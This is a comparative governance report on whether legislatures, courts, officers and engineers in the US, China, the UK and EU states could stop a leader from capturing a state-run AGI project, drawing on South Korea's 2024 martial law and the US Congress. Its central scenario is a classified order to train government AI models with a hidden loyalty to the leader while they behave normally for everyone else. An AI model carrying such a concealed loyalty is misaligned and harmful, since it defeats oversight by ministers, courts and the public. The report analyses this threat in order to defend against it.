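# Domestic checks on a state-run AGI project: the United States, China, the United Kingdom and EU states compared

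## The question, the candidate winners and what counts as a check

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. No developer has built it, but the leading AI companies treat it as a serious goal, and some officials and advisers want a government to run the effort. If a government did build AGI first, its leader might try to take personal control of it. Most of the people in a position to stop this would live in the same country, such as legislators, judges, military officers, civil servants and the project's own engineers. Their power to do so varies greatly between countries.

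### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ in strictness. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses several, most of which describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. The stricter definition suits a study of domestic checks because a leader who can replace nearly every official and soldier with a machine no longer needs their consent.

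A state-run AGI project is one that a single government owns, directs or controls, including through companies under contract. A joint project is one that several governments sponsor and oversee together. The winner is the state whose project reaches AGI first with a lead large enough to matter.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) ties the size of the first project's advantage to how quickly AI improves afterwards. If AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly produces a better one (an "intelligence explosion"), a lead of a few months could give the first project a decisive advantage over every other power. If progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and the lead makes little difference. Nobody knows which will happen. The paper argues only that the evidence does not rule out an explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project.

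Capture means that one leader, or a small group, gains control of the project that nobody else in the state can undo. A president who gives the project a bad order has not captured it if the legislature can reverse the order a month later. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a specialised body with response plans for critical situations, including "internal power grabs", military threats and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But a body inside the project is of limited use if it answers to the person grabbing power.

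A domestic check is a person or body inside a state that can learn of, delay, block or reverse a decision by the state's leader. Examples include a constitutional court, an auditor with access to the accounts, and a general who refuses an order.

Many checks exist only on paper. A check is formal if it exists in law, and effective if somebody would use it in the case at hand and the person being checked would obey. For example, the owners of a block of flats may have a legal right to inspect the managing agent's accounts and to dismiss the agent by majority vote. That check is merely formal if nobody has asked to see the accounts for ten years, most of the owners live elsewhere, the agent chairs the annual meeting, and the one resident who complained found that her repairs took longer.

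### The question

Proposals for AGI governance usually compare a national project with a joint one, and they tend to treat all national projects as one category. Forethought sorts possible developers into a private company, a single government and a consortium of governments. It prefers a consortium to a single government partly because other members can resist one that turns authoritarian. The companion paper on an international project is more specific, comparing it with a project run by the United States alone. Forethought does separate democracies from autocracies when it chooses members for a coalition, but it does not ask how much the comparison between a single government and a consortium would change if the single government were Chinese, British or German.

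It should shift, because a joint project is meant to reduce the danger of one person ending up in charge, and that danger depends on who inside the winning state could prevent it.

Forethought's reasoning shows why domestic checks matter so much here. It argues that a private company is the developer least likely to end up ruling anyone, because its government has far more hard power and can monitor and seize the company. A government running its own project has no such power above it, so Forethought turns to foreign pressure. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold chipmaking components, until the leading country shared the model weights. Such threats might keep a balance of power between states but would do little to keep one within the winning country, since a foreign government that obtained the weights could be content to leave that country's leader in personal control at home.

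### Who could win

The United States leads in AI capability. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American developer, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The US government's own estimate is similar. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored about 800 and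 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times as high.

Other measures make the race look closer. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. The Korean news article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the top American model.

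Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, its model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it looked about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen, which is a reason to trust the longer estimate more. A gap in points also differs from a gap in months, because on a test where every good model scores near the maximum, a small difference in score can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI compared publicly released models, so its estimate would not include a lead that a company kept to itself.

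It is harder to tell whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The German broadcaster DW reports that China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind, despite American curbs on the sale of advanced chips. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A Mozilla study, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found the same gap for Chinese open-weight models. But in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could widen to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A fair estimate for December 2026 is that China is four to nine months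 behind.

The United States also has the advantage in money and computing power. The Stanford index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion and counted 50 notable American models against 30 Chinese ones. Chinese companies have had fewer advanced chips to work with, and DW says they have responded with dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In a government takeover, Washington would have to deal with only three companies to get nearly everything, while Beijing would have to choose among many or force them to combine, but could pool chips and staff that are now scattered.

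A Chinese victory is still likely enough to consider. The United States could lose a lead of some months if the model weights were stolen, if it paused development, or if China decided to concentrate its resources.

The United Kingdom and the member states of the European Union are far less likely winners. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and France's Mistral has never led Epoch's index. Their chances improve if AGI takes longer to arrive. Forethought thinks that democracies outside the United States could then build up their own capabilities, perhaps through an "Airbus for AGI". These countries also matter because Forethought's proposed joint project would have the UK, Germany and the Netherlands, but not France, among its founding members. The checks on a British or German leader would affect how that leader voted in the project.

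Outsiders include the Gulf states, which have money and energy but depend on imported chips, and Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply chain but have not produced a frontier model.

### How a government comes to run a project

Companies still build the leading models. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the head of each frontier company alone makes the decisions about release, much as an American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. But in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". So far, Washington has set up more modest initiatives: the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science, and the Super Intelligence Force,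 which ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) describes as a task force to coordinate federal efforts.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type programme in China either when they surveyed its policy for The Wire China in 2025, and China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. They saw the race as one between American companies, with China as the justification. Their survey is more than a year old, and China could have changed its policy since then without announcing it. This report therefore compares countries' checks on a project that a government might create or take over.

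It could do so by buying shares. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). A month later Moon relayed a *Financial Times* account that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a figure of five percent (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). A stake of that size would bring a share of the profits but very little control. Some advocate full nationalisation, including Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Adam Thierer opposes even milder forms of government involvement in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political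 control.

A government can also take control through contracts, which is quieter and probably easier. It pays for the training runs and sets the specification and the secrecy rules, while the company's staff do the work. The Manhattan Project largely worked this way. The Army was in charge, and DuPont and the University of California operated major sites. Forethought's joint project would also use contractors. Contracts matter for the question of capture because they keep a second organisation involved, whose lawyers and directors might refuse an order.

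Emergency powers are faster. If a government decides that a company is too powerful, or a rival too close, it can invoke national security and compel the company to cooperate. Forethought expects something like this if a private company gets near AGI first, and fears that the resulting project would be "set up in haste". Haste weakens checks because officials who write rules in a crisis tend to leave out the people who would slow them down.

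In China, the Communist Party can direct the managers of private and state-owned companies without buying shares or declaring an emergency. It does not always use this power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to a 2025 law that promised private businesses stronger protection and signalled looser state control, but the Party can tighten that control again.

### Four constitutional arrangements

The countries divide power in ways that rest on four different principles.

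The United States relies on separation of powers. Congress makes the laws and approves spending, the president runs the executive and commands the armed forces, and the courts decide disputes, so that each can block the others. This works only when people in one branch are willing to oppose another, and members of Congress from the president's party are often unwilling to oppose the president.

In the United Kingdom, the principle is parliamentary sovereignty, which means that Parliament can make or repeal any law and no court can strike down its Acts. Judges can still rule that a minister has exceeded the powers Parliament granted, but a prime minister with a firm majority can usually get Parliament to grant more.

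France and Germany, like most EU states, have constitutional supremacy. The constitution binds parliament, and a court can enforce it against a statute. A leader can lawfully remove a constitutional limit only by amending the constitution, which takes more than an ordinary majority, and some principles in Germany's constitution cannot be amended.

China's constitution establishes the leadership of the Communist Party, which directs the state, the courts and the army. The courts and the legislature work under the Party and have no independent standing against it, so a check on the Party's leader has to come from other senior Party members.

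## How to judge whether a check would hold

A constitution shows who may stop a leader. To judge who actually would, ask five questions about every person or body that might act as a check:

1. Can the leader dismiss or replace them?
2. Would they learn of the decision in time?
3. Do they have the legal power to stop it?
4. Who would have to obey them, and would those people do so?
5. Can they act before the decision takes effect?

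One bad answer is usually enough to make a check useless. A judge with a lifetime post and the power to annul an order can do nothing until someone brings the order to her. But one person can supply what another lacks. For example, an engineer who knows about the order but has no power over it can tell a legislative committee that has that power.

### The theory behind the questions

The concern about dismissal is old. In *The Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Madison wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own, so he argued that its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of other branches or setting their pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, partly because people with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also thought officials needed "constitutional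 means, and personal motives" to resist the other branches. He hoped to supply the motive by tying a person's ambition to the powers of the office. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work, for example, ends up with a less important job.

Party loyalty weakens that tie. Law & Liberty's *A (Long) Path to Reforming Our Administrative State* cites the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, who in 2006 called for a separation of parties instead of powers. The question about dismissal therefore has to cover party discipline too, because a leader who cannot sack a legislator may still be able to deny her the party's nomination.

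*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some are institutions, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, and others are parties, such as the members of a governing coalition. The definition does not require free elections, and a review of Tsebelis's later book from the Independent Institute notes that Soviet politics also involved veto players.

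An additional veto player adds resistance only if it would reject a change that the existing players would accept. Suppose a policy is now at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each player accepts any change that brings it closer to the point they prefer. The leader wants 8 and the first chamber of parliament wants 7, so both will accept a move to anywhere between 5 and 9. A court whose judges want 7.5 would accept all of those moves, so requiring its consent adds no protection. A second chamber that wants 3 would block them all.

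Tsebelis calls a player like this court "absorbed", and he thinks constitutional courts usually are, because politicians choose the judges. *The German Constitutional Court as Veto Player*, by Hönnige, Engst and colleagues, contrasts his view with the more common one that courts can block a government's legislation.

The theory fits a secret order less well, because a leader who gives one does not ask for anyone's agreement. Once people have carried out the order, the result is the new status quo, and reversing it by law requires the consent of the same veto players. A secret order could therefore be harder to undo in a country with many veto players than in one with few. To stop such an order, veto players need to learn of it and act quickly, as well as have the legal power to refuse consent.

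Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that neither statutes nor the separation of powers seriously constrains a US president. Congress and the courts know less than the executive and move more slowly. In a crisis, Congress gives the executive broad new powers, and judges intervene late and rarely. By the book's count, court orders accounted for less than 4 percent of releases from the prison at Guantánamo Bay. Posner and Vermeule think public opinion holds presidents back. Voters cannot see whether a president means well, so a president who wants their trust must do things that an ill-intentioned one would be unwilling to do, such as disclosing information or sharing power with opponents.

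Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, replies that law and politics work together and that neither can replace the other. During the financial crisis of September 2008, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, knelt before the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, and pleaded for legislation. He would have had little reason to do so if the executive could do as it liked in a crisis. Congress later kept President Obama from emptying Guantánamo by attaching conditions to spending bills. Obama's opponents had political reasons to resist him, and Congress's legal control over spending allowed them to do so.

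Huq's examples only partly apply to an AGI project. Paulson needed money that only Congress could grant, whereas a leader who changes the instructions of an AI model that the state has already paid for may need nothing from the legislature. Secrecy is a bigger problem for Posner and Vermeule's account. Voters cannot punish a leader for an order they have never heard of, and a leader who expects the order to remove any electoral threat has little need for their trust. If public opinion were the only real constraint, almost nothing would prevent a secret seizure of an AGI project. Protection has to come from people who have a right to look inside the project and a reason to object to what they find.

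### The test order

The scenario is the same for every country. A state-run project is about to train the models that the ministries, the intelligence services and the armed forces will use. The leader sends the project's director a classified order that the models must obey only the leader's office. They should still carry out everyone else's routine requests, so that nobody notices a difference. But if a minister, a judge or a project manager gives an instruction that conflicts with the leader's wishes, the models should follow the leader. The order includes a plausible reason, such as protection against foreign sabotage. Only the director, a few engineers and a security official know about it, and training and release will take several weeks.

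Making AI reliable would not solve this problem. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, points out that a perfectly aligned model can still serve someone staging a coup. The companies that supply the models may not notice, since government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use the models. The article also argues that takeovers usually depend on secrecy, because too many people would object if they knew. The people who know about the test order are therefore unusually important.

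The order takes effect, and the leader has captured the project, once the altered models run in so many places that nobody can retrain them or switch them off without the leader's consent. To stop the order before then, somebody has to block it, or reverse it and have engineers who do not answer to the leader confirm that no hidden loyalty remains.

A resignation, an ignored court ruling, or a leak that leads to nothing would not count as stopping the project. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time. A conviction years later would come too late, although the fear of one might make an engineer hesitate.

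The verdict on each country covers whether anyone would probably stop the order, who would do it, and which of the five questions would give them the most trouble.

### South Korea's night of martial law

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to overpower his country's parliament in December 2024 is documented in enough detail to try out the procedure. Yoon, who was elected, faced a National Assembly that the opposition controlled. On the night of 3 December he called 11 members of his cabinet to his office. The law required the cabinet to deliberate before he could declare martial law, but several participants testified that he merely informed them of his decision, according to Kim Tong-hyung (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, and nine other members were called late or not at all. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law...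 Tells Military Commanders "Disobedience Will Be Treason"* reported that the army's chief of staff, Park An-su, told lawmakers he learned of martial law only after the fact.

Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law when a majority in parliament demands it, according to DW, so lawmakers set off for the Assembly at once. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey and asked citizens to come and help. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes the footage of him climbing over a fence to get in.

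Special forces were supposed to reach the Assembly by 11 p.m., but their helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it at 10:46. He refused three times in all because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. When the helicopters finally arrived at 11:40, Park had already become martial law commander, less than an hour after Yoon's broadcast, and the military had announced a ban on political activity.

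By around midnight more than 150 lawmakers had arrived, enough for a quorum, though many still had to get past soldiers to reach the chamber. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had been phoning the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to hurry him. Kwak testified that Kim called at least ten times (The Korea Times, 2024), and that Yoon told him to break down the doors and pull out the people inside. Yoon's lawyers denied this, but the Constitutional Court later found that he had given such an order.

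Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops to wait rather than cross Seogang Bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Other units went ahead. At 12:24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture in the hallways.

At 1:02 a.m. all 190 lawmakers present, some of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave within the hour. Yoon did not say he would accept the vote until 4:27, and his cabinet lifted martial law a few minutes later.

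Removing him took longer. A first impeachment motion lapsed when most of his party stayed away, and the Assembly passed a second on 14 December. On 3 January 2025 investigators went to his residence to arrest him but gave up when his security team stood in their way, according to Jo and Lee (2025), *South Korea calls off bid to arrest impeached president after standoff*. He was formally arrested on 19 January.

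The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April, 111 days after it received the case. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that removal needed six votes and only eight of the nine seats were filled, so three dissenters could have kept him in office.

In February 2026 a trial court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection. It ruled that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that the Seoul High Court will decide his appeal on 26 January 2027. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for bypassing the cabinet and partly for using his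 security forces to resist arrest.

The five questions sort the possible checks on Yoon as follows.

| Check | Could Yoon remove them? | Did they know in time? | Did they have legal power to stop him? | Who had to obey? | Were they fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Yes | Barely, and nine members did not | A right to deliberate beforehand | Yoon, who ignored them | No |
| National Assembly | No | Yes, from television | Yes, by majority vote | Yoon, the cabinet, soldiers and police | Yes, in 2 hours 35 minutes |
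| Field commanders | Yes, but hardly within the hour | Yes, when their orders arrived | Only to refuse unlawful orders | Their own troops | Yes |
| Constitutional Court | No | Yes | Yes, by removing him | Yoon and all state officials | No, it needed months |

Only the Assembly does well in every column, and it nearly failed in the last. Lawmakers did not have a quorum until around midnight, so if the special forces had landed at 11 p.m. as planned, they would have had about an hour to secure the chamber before a vote was possible. Colonel Kim's refusals delayed the landing by most of that hour.

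The Constitutional Court similarly attributed the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively, according to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, The Korea Herald's translation of the verdict. In *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, Kwak Nohyun (2025) also credits the lawmakers who climbed the walls and the agreement between parties.

The outcome therefore depended on whether officers obeyed and whether lawmakers had time to act, and both depended on what they knew. Yoon had told the whole country what he was doing, so lawmakers knew to hurry and officers had reason to suspect their orders. The Assembly's independence and legal power were just as necessary, but nobody had seriously doubted them beforehand.

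The night also supports Huq against Posner and Vermeule. Public anger brought crowds to the gates, but the constitution gave them a definite goal: to get a majority of lawmakers into one room. The vote then gave hesitant soldiers a lawful reason to go home. The Korea Times describes troops who had orders to seize servers from the election commission and who ate instant noodles at a nearby convenience store until the Assembly had voted. No servers left the building, but that account relies partly on a lawmaker's praise for the soldiers, and the Constitutional Court found that troops at the commission did confiscate phones and film the computer systems.

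Other countries can't count on the same luck. The Diplomat (2025) emphasises how vague the orders were, and Colonel Kim objected to the lack of a clear mission, an easier objection for an officer to make than that the president is breaking the law. The secrecy that kept ministers from objecting had also left commanders unable to explain what they wanted. A president who had prepared a convincing cover story might have got the helicopters through. More troops could also have followed. One lawmaker told The Asia Business Daily of a plan to move two more airborne units to Seoul on 4 December.

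### Common mistakes

People who assess a country's checks often count bodies without asking whether they are independent. About twenty members of Yoon's cabinet had a right to deliberate on martial law, but he had appointed them all, and they gave South Korea no more protection than one reluctant minister would have. The same is true of a legislature, an oversight committee and an audit office whose members all owe their positions to one party leader. An index score that rises with each institution a country has can overstate its checks for the same reason.

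Reading the constitution is not enough to judge whether a check would hold. On paper, South Korea's cabinet was one of the main safeguards against an unjustified declaration of martial law, while a colonel in charge of airspace had no significant constitutional role. Legal authority was also not enough in January 2025, when investigators had the law on their side but failed to arrest Yoon because his guards still obeyed him.

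The evidence to look for is a case in which the check acted against a sitting leader, preferably one from the same party, over something the leader badly wanted. Whether the leader gave in indicates whether the check would hold again. A body that has never faced such a case might still hold, but its legal powers alone are weak evidence that it would.

The most serious mistake in judging a check on an AGI project is to ignore secrecy. Around October 2024, two months before he declared martial law, Yoon ordered a covert drone flight into Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for the declaration. South Korea had the same Assembly and courts, and largely the same officers, as it did in December, but the operation went ahead. Prosecutors did not charge him over it until November 2025. *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (Xinhua, 2026) reports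 that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court set his sentence for the operation at 23 years.

The test order is much more like the drone flight than the television broadcast. It might be even harder to stop, because the drone flight needed a chain of officers and crews, while a handful of engineers could alter a model, and AI may eventually do the engineers' work too.

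## The United States: money, law and inquiry in Congress

If an American president gave the test order, Congress would have the formal power to refuse to pay for the AGI project, write rules for it, question its staff under oath and remove the president from office. But several of these powers require either the president's signature or many votes from the president's party, and none would work against an order that nobody in Congress knew about.

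### What Congress can do

Under the Constitution, the executive may spend only money that Congress has appropriated, meaning approved by law for a given purpose. An AGI project needs chips, electricity and staff every year, so it would have to keep asking Congress for money, and Congress could refuse or set conditions. For example, Congress could bar the project from spending anything on training a model until an outside inspector had read the model's instructions.

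Refusal is the easiest of these powers to use, because a majority in either chamber is enough and the president cannot veto a bill that Congress never passed. But Congress usually funds many programmes in one bill, so refusing to fund one can also hold up the pay of soldiers and air traffic controllers. The government's current funding runs out on 11 December, and it will shut down if Congress passes nothing (Zengerle, 2026, *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*). President Trump has asked for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion, up from about $950 billion, and another $67 billion for the war he began against Iran in February. Democrats say they will not approve a budget of that size next year.

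Congress can strengthen a president by providing money without conditions. In Talking Points Memo's *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump's Iran War*, Katherine Ebright, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, says past presidents have cited military spending bills as proof that Congress approved a war it never authorised. The Supreme Court has not settled whether that argument is valid. A president could similarly claim that Congress, by funding an AGI project, had accepted however the White House chose to run it.

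An authorising statute sets up a programme and defines what its officials may do. Congress could use one to require two signatures for any change in whom the models obey, give inspectors permanent access to training runs, and make it a crime to build a hidden loyalty into a model. The law would also bind later presidents, because no president can repeal a statute alone.

The annual defence bill is a convenient place for rules of this kind because Congress has passed it every year for more than sixty years, and presidents rarely veto it because the armed forces depend on it. Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* mentions a rule Congress added this way that requires the executive to report defensive attacks even when they do not start the legal time limit on a war. A separate intelligence bill sets rules for the spy agencies.

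Other laws determine who in Congress hears about secrets. The defence secretary can restrict reports on the most sensitive military programmes to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The president can restrict reports on covert action abroad to eight congressional leaders. Even these members might not hear of the test order, since the White House could treat it as a technical security measure inside a programme they already knew about.

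Committees can also issue subpoenas, which order a witness to testify or hand over documents. The chair or a majority of members decides, so the minority party cannot force an inquiry. If a witness refuses, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the prosecutors work for the Justice Department, and so for the president. Congress can also sue, but that is slow. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Donald McGahn, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

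The Senate votes on the president's nominees for senior posts, so senators could refuse to confirm a project director who would not promise to tell them about any order like the test order. But a president can often avoid a confirmation vote for months by naming an acting official, or give the work to someone who already holds another post.

Congress can remove a president only by impeachment. The House brings charges by a simple majority, and the Senate convicts by two thirds of the members present. The House has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, but the Senate has convicted none. In February 2021, 57 senators, including seven Republicans, voted to convict Trump, ten fewer than needed.

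### Overriding a veto

When a president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again. If everyone votes, 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators can therefore block an override. Almost every president's party has held more than a third of the seats in at least one chamber, which is enough to sustain a veto if the party stays united.

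Many statutes once let one or both chambers of Congress cancel an executive action by a simple majority, without the president being able to veto the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that this was unconstitutional. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the result for war powers an inversion of the Constitution, because Congress now needs two thirds to stop a war that a president began alone, when starting one should have required a majority in Congress. Similarly, if Congress gives a president broad authority over an AGI project in a moment of alarm, it will probably need two thirds of both chambers to take that authority back.

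Getting a bill to the president can itself be hard. As Lawfare explains, a Speaker who keeps the majority party in line can stop the House from voting on a bill that most members support. In the Senate, a single senator can usually hold up a bill by filibuster, and ending the debate takes 60 votes.

Congress does sometimes override vetoes. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, and within ten days the House had overridden him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Most Republicans who voted supported the override. That is good evidence that a president's party will resist when a bill matters to it, though Trump had lost the election and had less than a month left in office.

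### The Manhattan Project and the Act of 1946

The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The project first drew on funds that the president and the Army already controlled, but by early 1944 it needed more than they could hide without help from congressional leaders. In February the war secretary, Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, and the scientific administrator Vannevar Bush told the Speaker and the House leaders of both parties about the bomb. A few senior senators learned of it in June. The leaders then secured the money under vague headings in the Army's budget.

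Some members nearly found out on their own. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked in 1943 about a plant in Washington State. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman received a full account of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Around the same time, a representative threatened to challenge the spending in public, so the Army took him and four colleagues on a tour of its plant in Tennessee.

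The leaders who knew could have refused the money, and some belonged to the opposition, so they were a real check on whether the project went ahead. They had much less control over how it ran, because they lacked the staff and technical knowledge to ask about it. Members in their position would probably not notice the test order.

After the war, many of the project's scientists campaigned against a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large role in atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put the bomb plants and nuclear material under five civilian commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

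The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and at most five of each nine from the same party. The commissioners had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so it did not need to know what to ask for, and it employed its own experts. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could send bills to both chambers, which made it one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had.

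An AGI project could use a committee like that, although the original had faults. It became an enthusiastic promoter of the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. The larger problem is that the Act took control of the bomb from the generals but left it with the president. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit the president's sole authority to launch a nuclear first strike. "Civilian control" is therefore the wrong goal for an AGI project if it only means control by the president.

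### Building a programme without asking Congress

Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest how far a president can get before Congress has to vote. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post in early October 2026. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no statutory authority, budget or place in the structure of government. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. All four already had government jobs, so Trump did not need Congress to create posts for them.

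The Force is far from an AGI project. It will work for 120 days and then make recommendations, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation could soon be out of date. He has a point about technical rules, which AI could overtake within months, but a law on who may give the models orders would stay relevant much longer. The administration prefers voluntary arrangements, such as the Commerce Department's reviews of new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A president can set up such reviews, and end them, without Congress.

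The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science, involves more money. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it and chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Agencies have wide discretion over research funds that Congress has already approved, so a White House can assemble a large programme by asking each agency to contribute.

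It could hardly pay for AGI this way, because five billion dollars is less than 2 percent of the private investment in American AI that Stanford's index counted. Unless the leading companies paid for it themselves, a project on their scale would need new appropriations, and Congress could attach conditions to them.

Government stakes in AI companies would make that more likely. According to Lichtenberg, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, made a similar case days before Trump raised the idea in June. A bill might therefore attract votes from both left and right. Trump might not need a bill, because in August 2025 his administration turned grants that Congress had approved for chipmaking into a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. Dividends from such a stake normally go to the Treasury and can't be spent without an appropriation, but influence over a company is harder for Congress to control.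 If the president asked a partly state-owned company to change a model and the company paid for the training, Congress would receive no request for money.

Presidents' staff have previously used money that Congress did not appropriate. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff funded them anyway, with money from foreign governments, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. The scheme collapsed in late 1986, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales.

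### The votes on the Iran war

The war on Iran was public, so it tests what Congress can do when it has the information it needs. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and Congress had not authorised the war. In the first week of March, a resolution to limit the war failed 47 to 53 in the Senate and another failed 212 to 219 in the House, as JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026) reported. Only one Republican senator voted for the Senate resolution.

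The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to get approval from Congress or stop fighting. The deadline fell on 1 May. Trump declared that a ceasefire had "terminated" hostilities, The Jerusalem Post reported, and did not ask for approval. A president could avoid any law that required reporting major changes to an AI model in the same way, because the president's lawyers would be the first to decide which changes were major.

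Opposition to the Iran war grew slowly in Congress. In May a resolution failed in the House on a tie of 212 votes each. In June the House passed one by 215 to 208, with four Republicans in favour (Prothom Alo, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). The Senate was so evenly divided that attendance could affect the result. On 16 June a motion on a similar measure failed there by 47 to 48, although four Republicans supported it (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution*). A week later the same four senators helped to pass the House's resolution by 50 to 48.

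Both chambers had now told the president to withdraw, and the war went on. They had used a kind of resolution that does not go to the president, so Trump could not veto it, but NPR's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) explains that it was not legally binding. Trump could have vetoed a binding version. With 98 senators voting, an override would have taken 66 votes, 16 more than the resolution received. No war powers resolution has ever survived a veto, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

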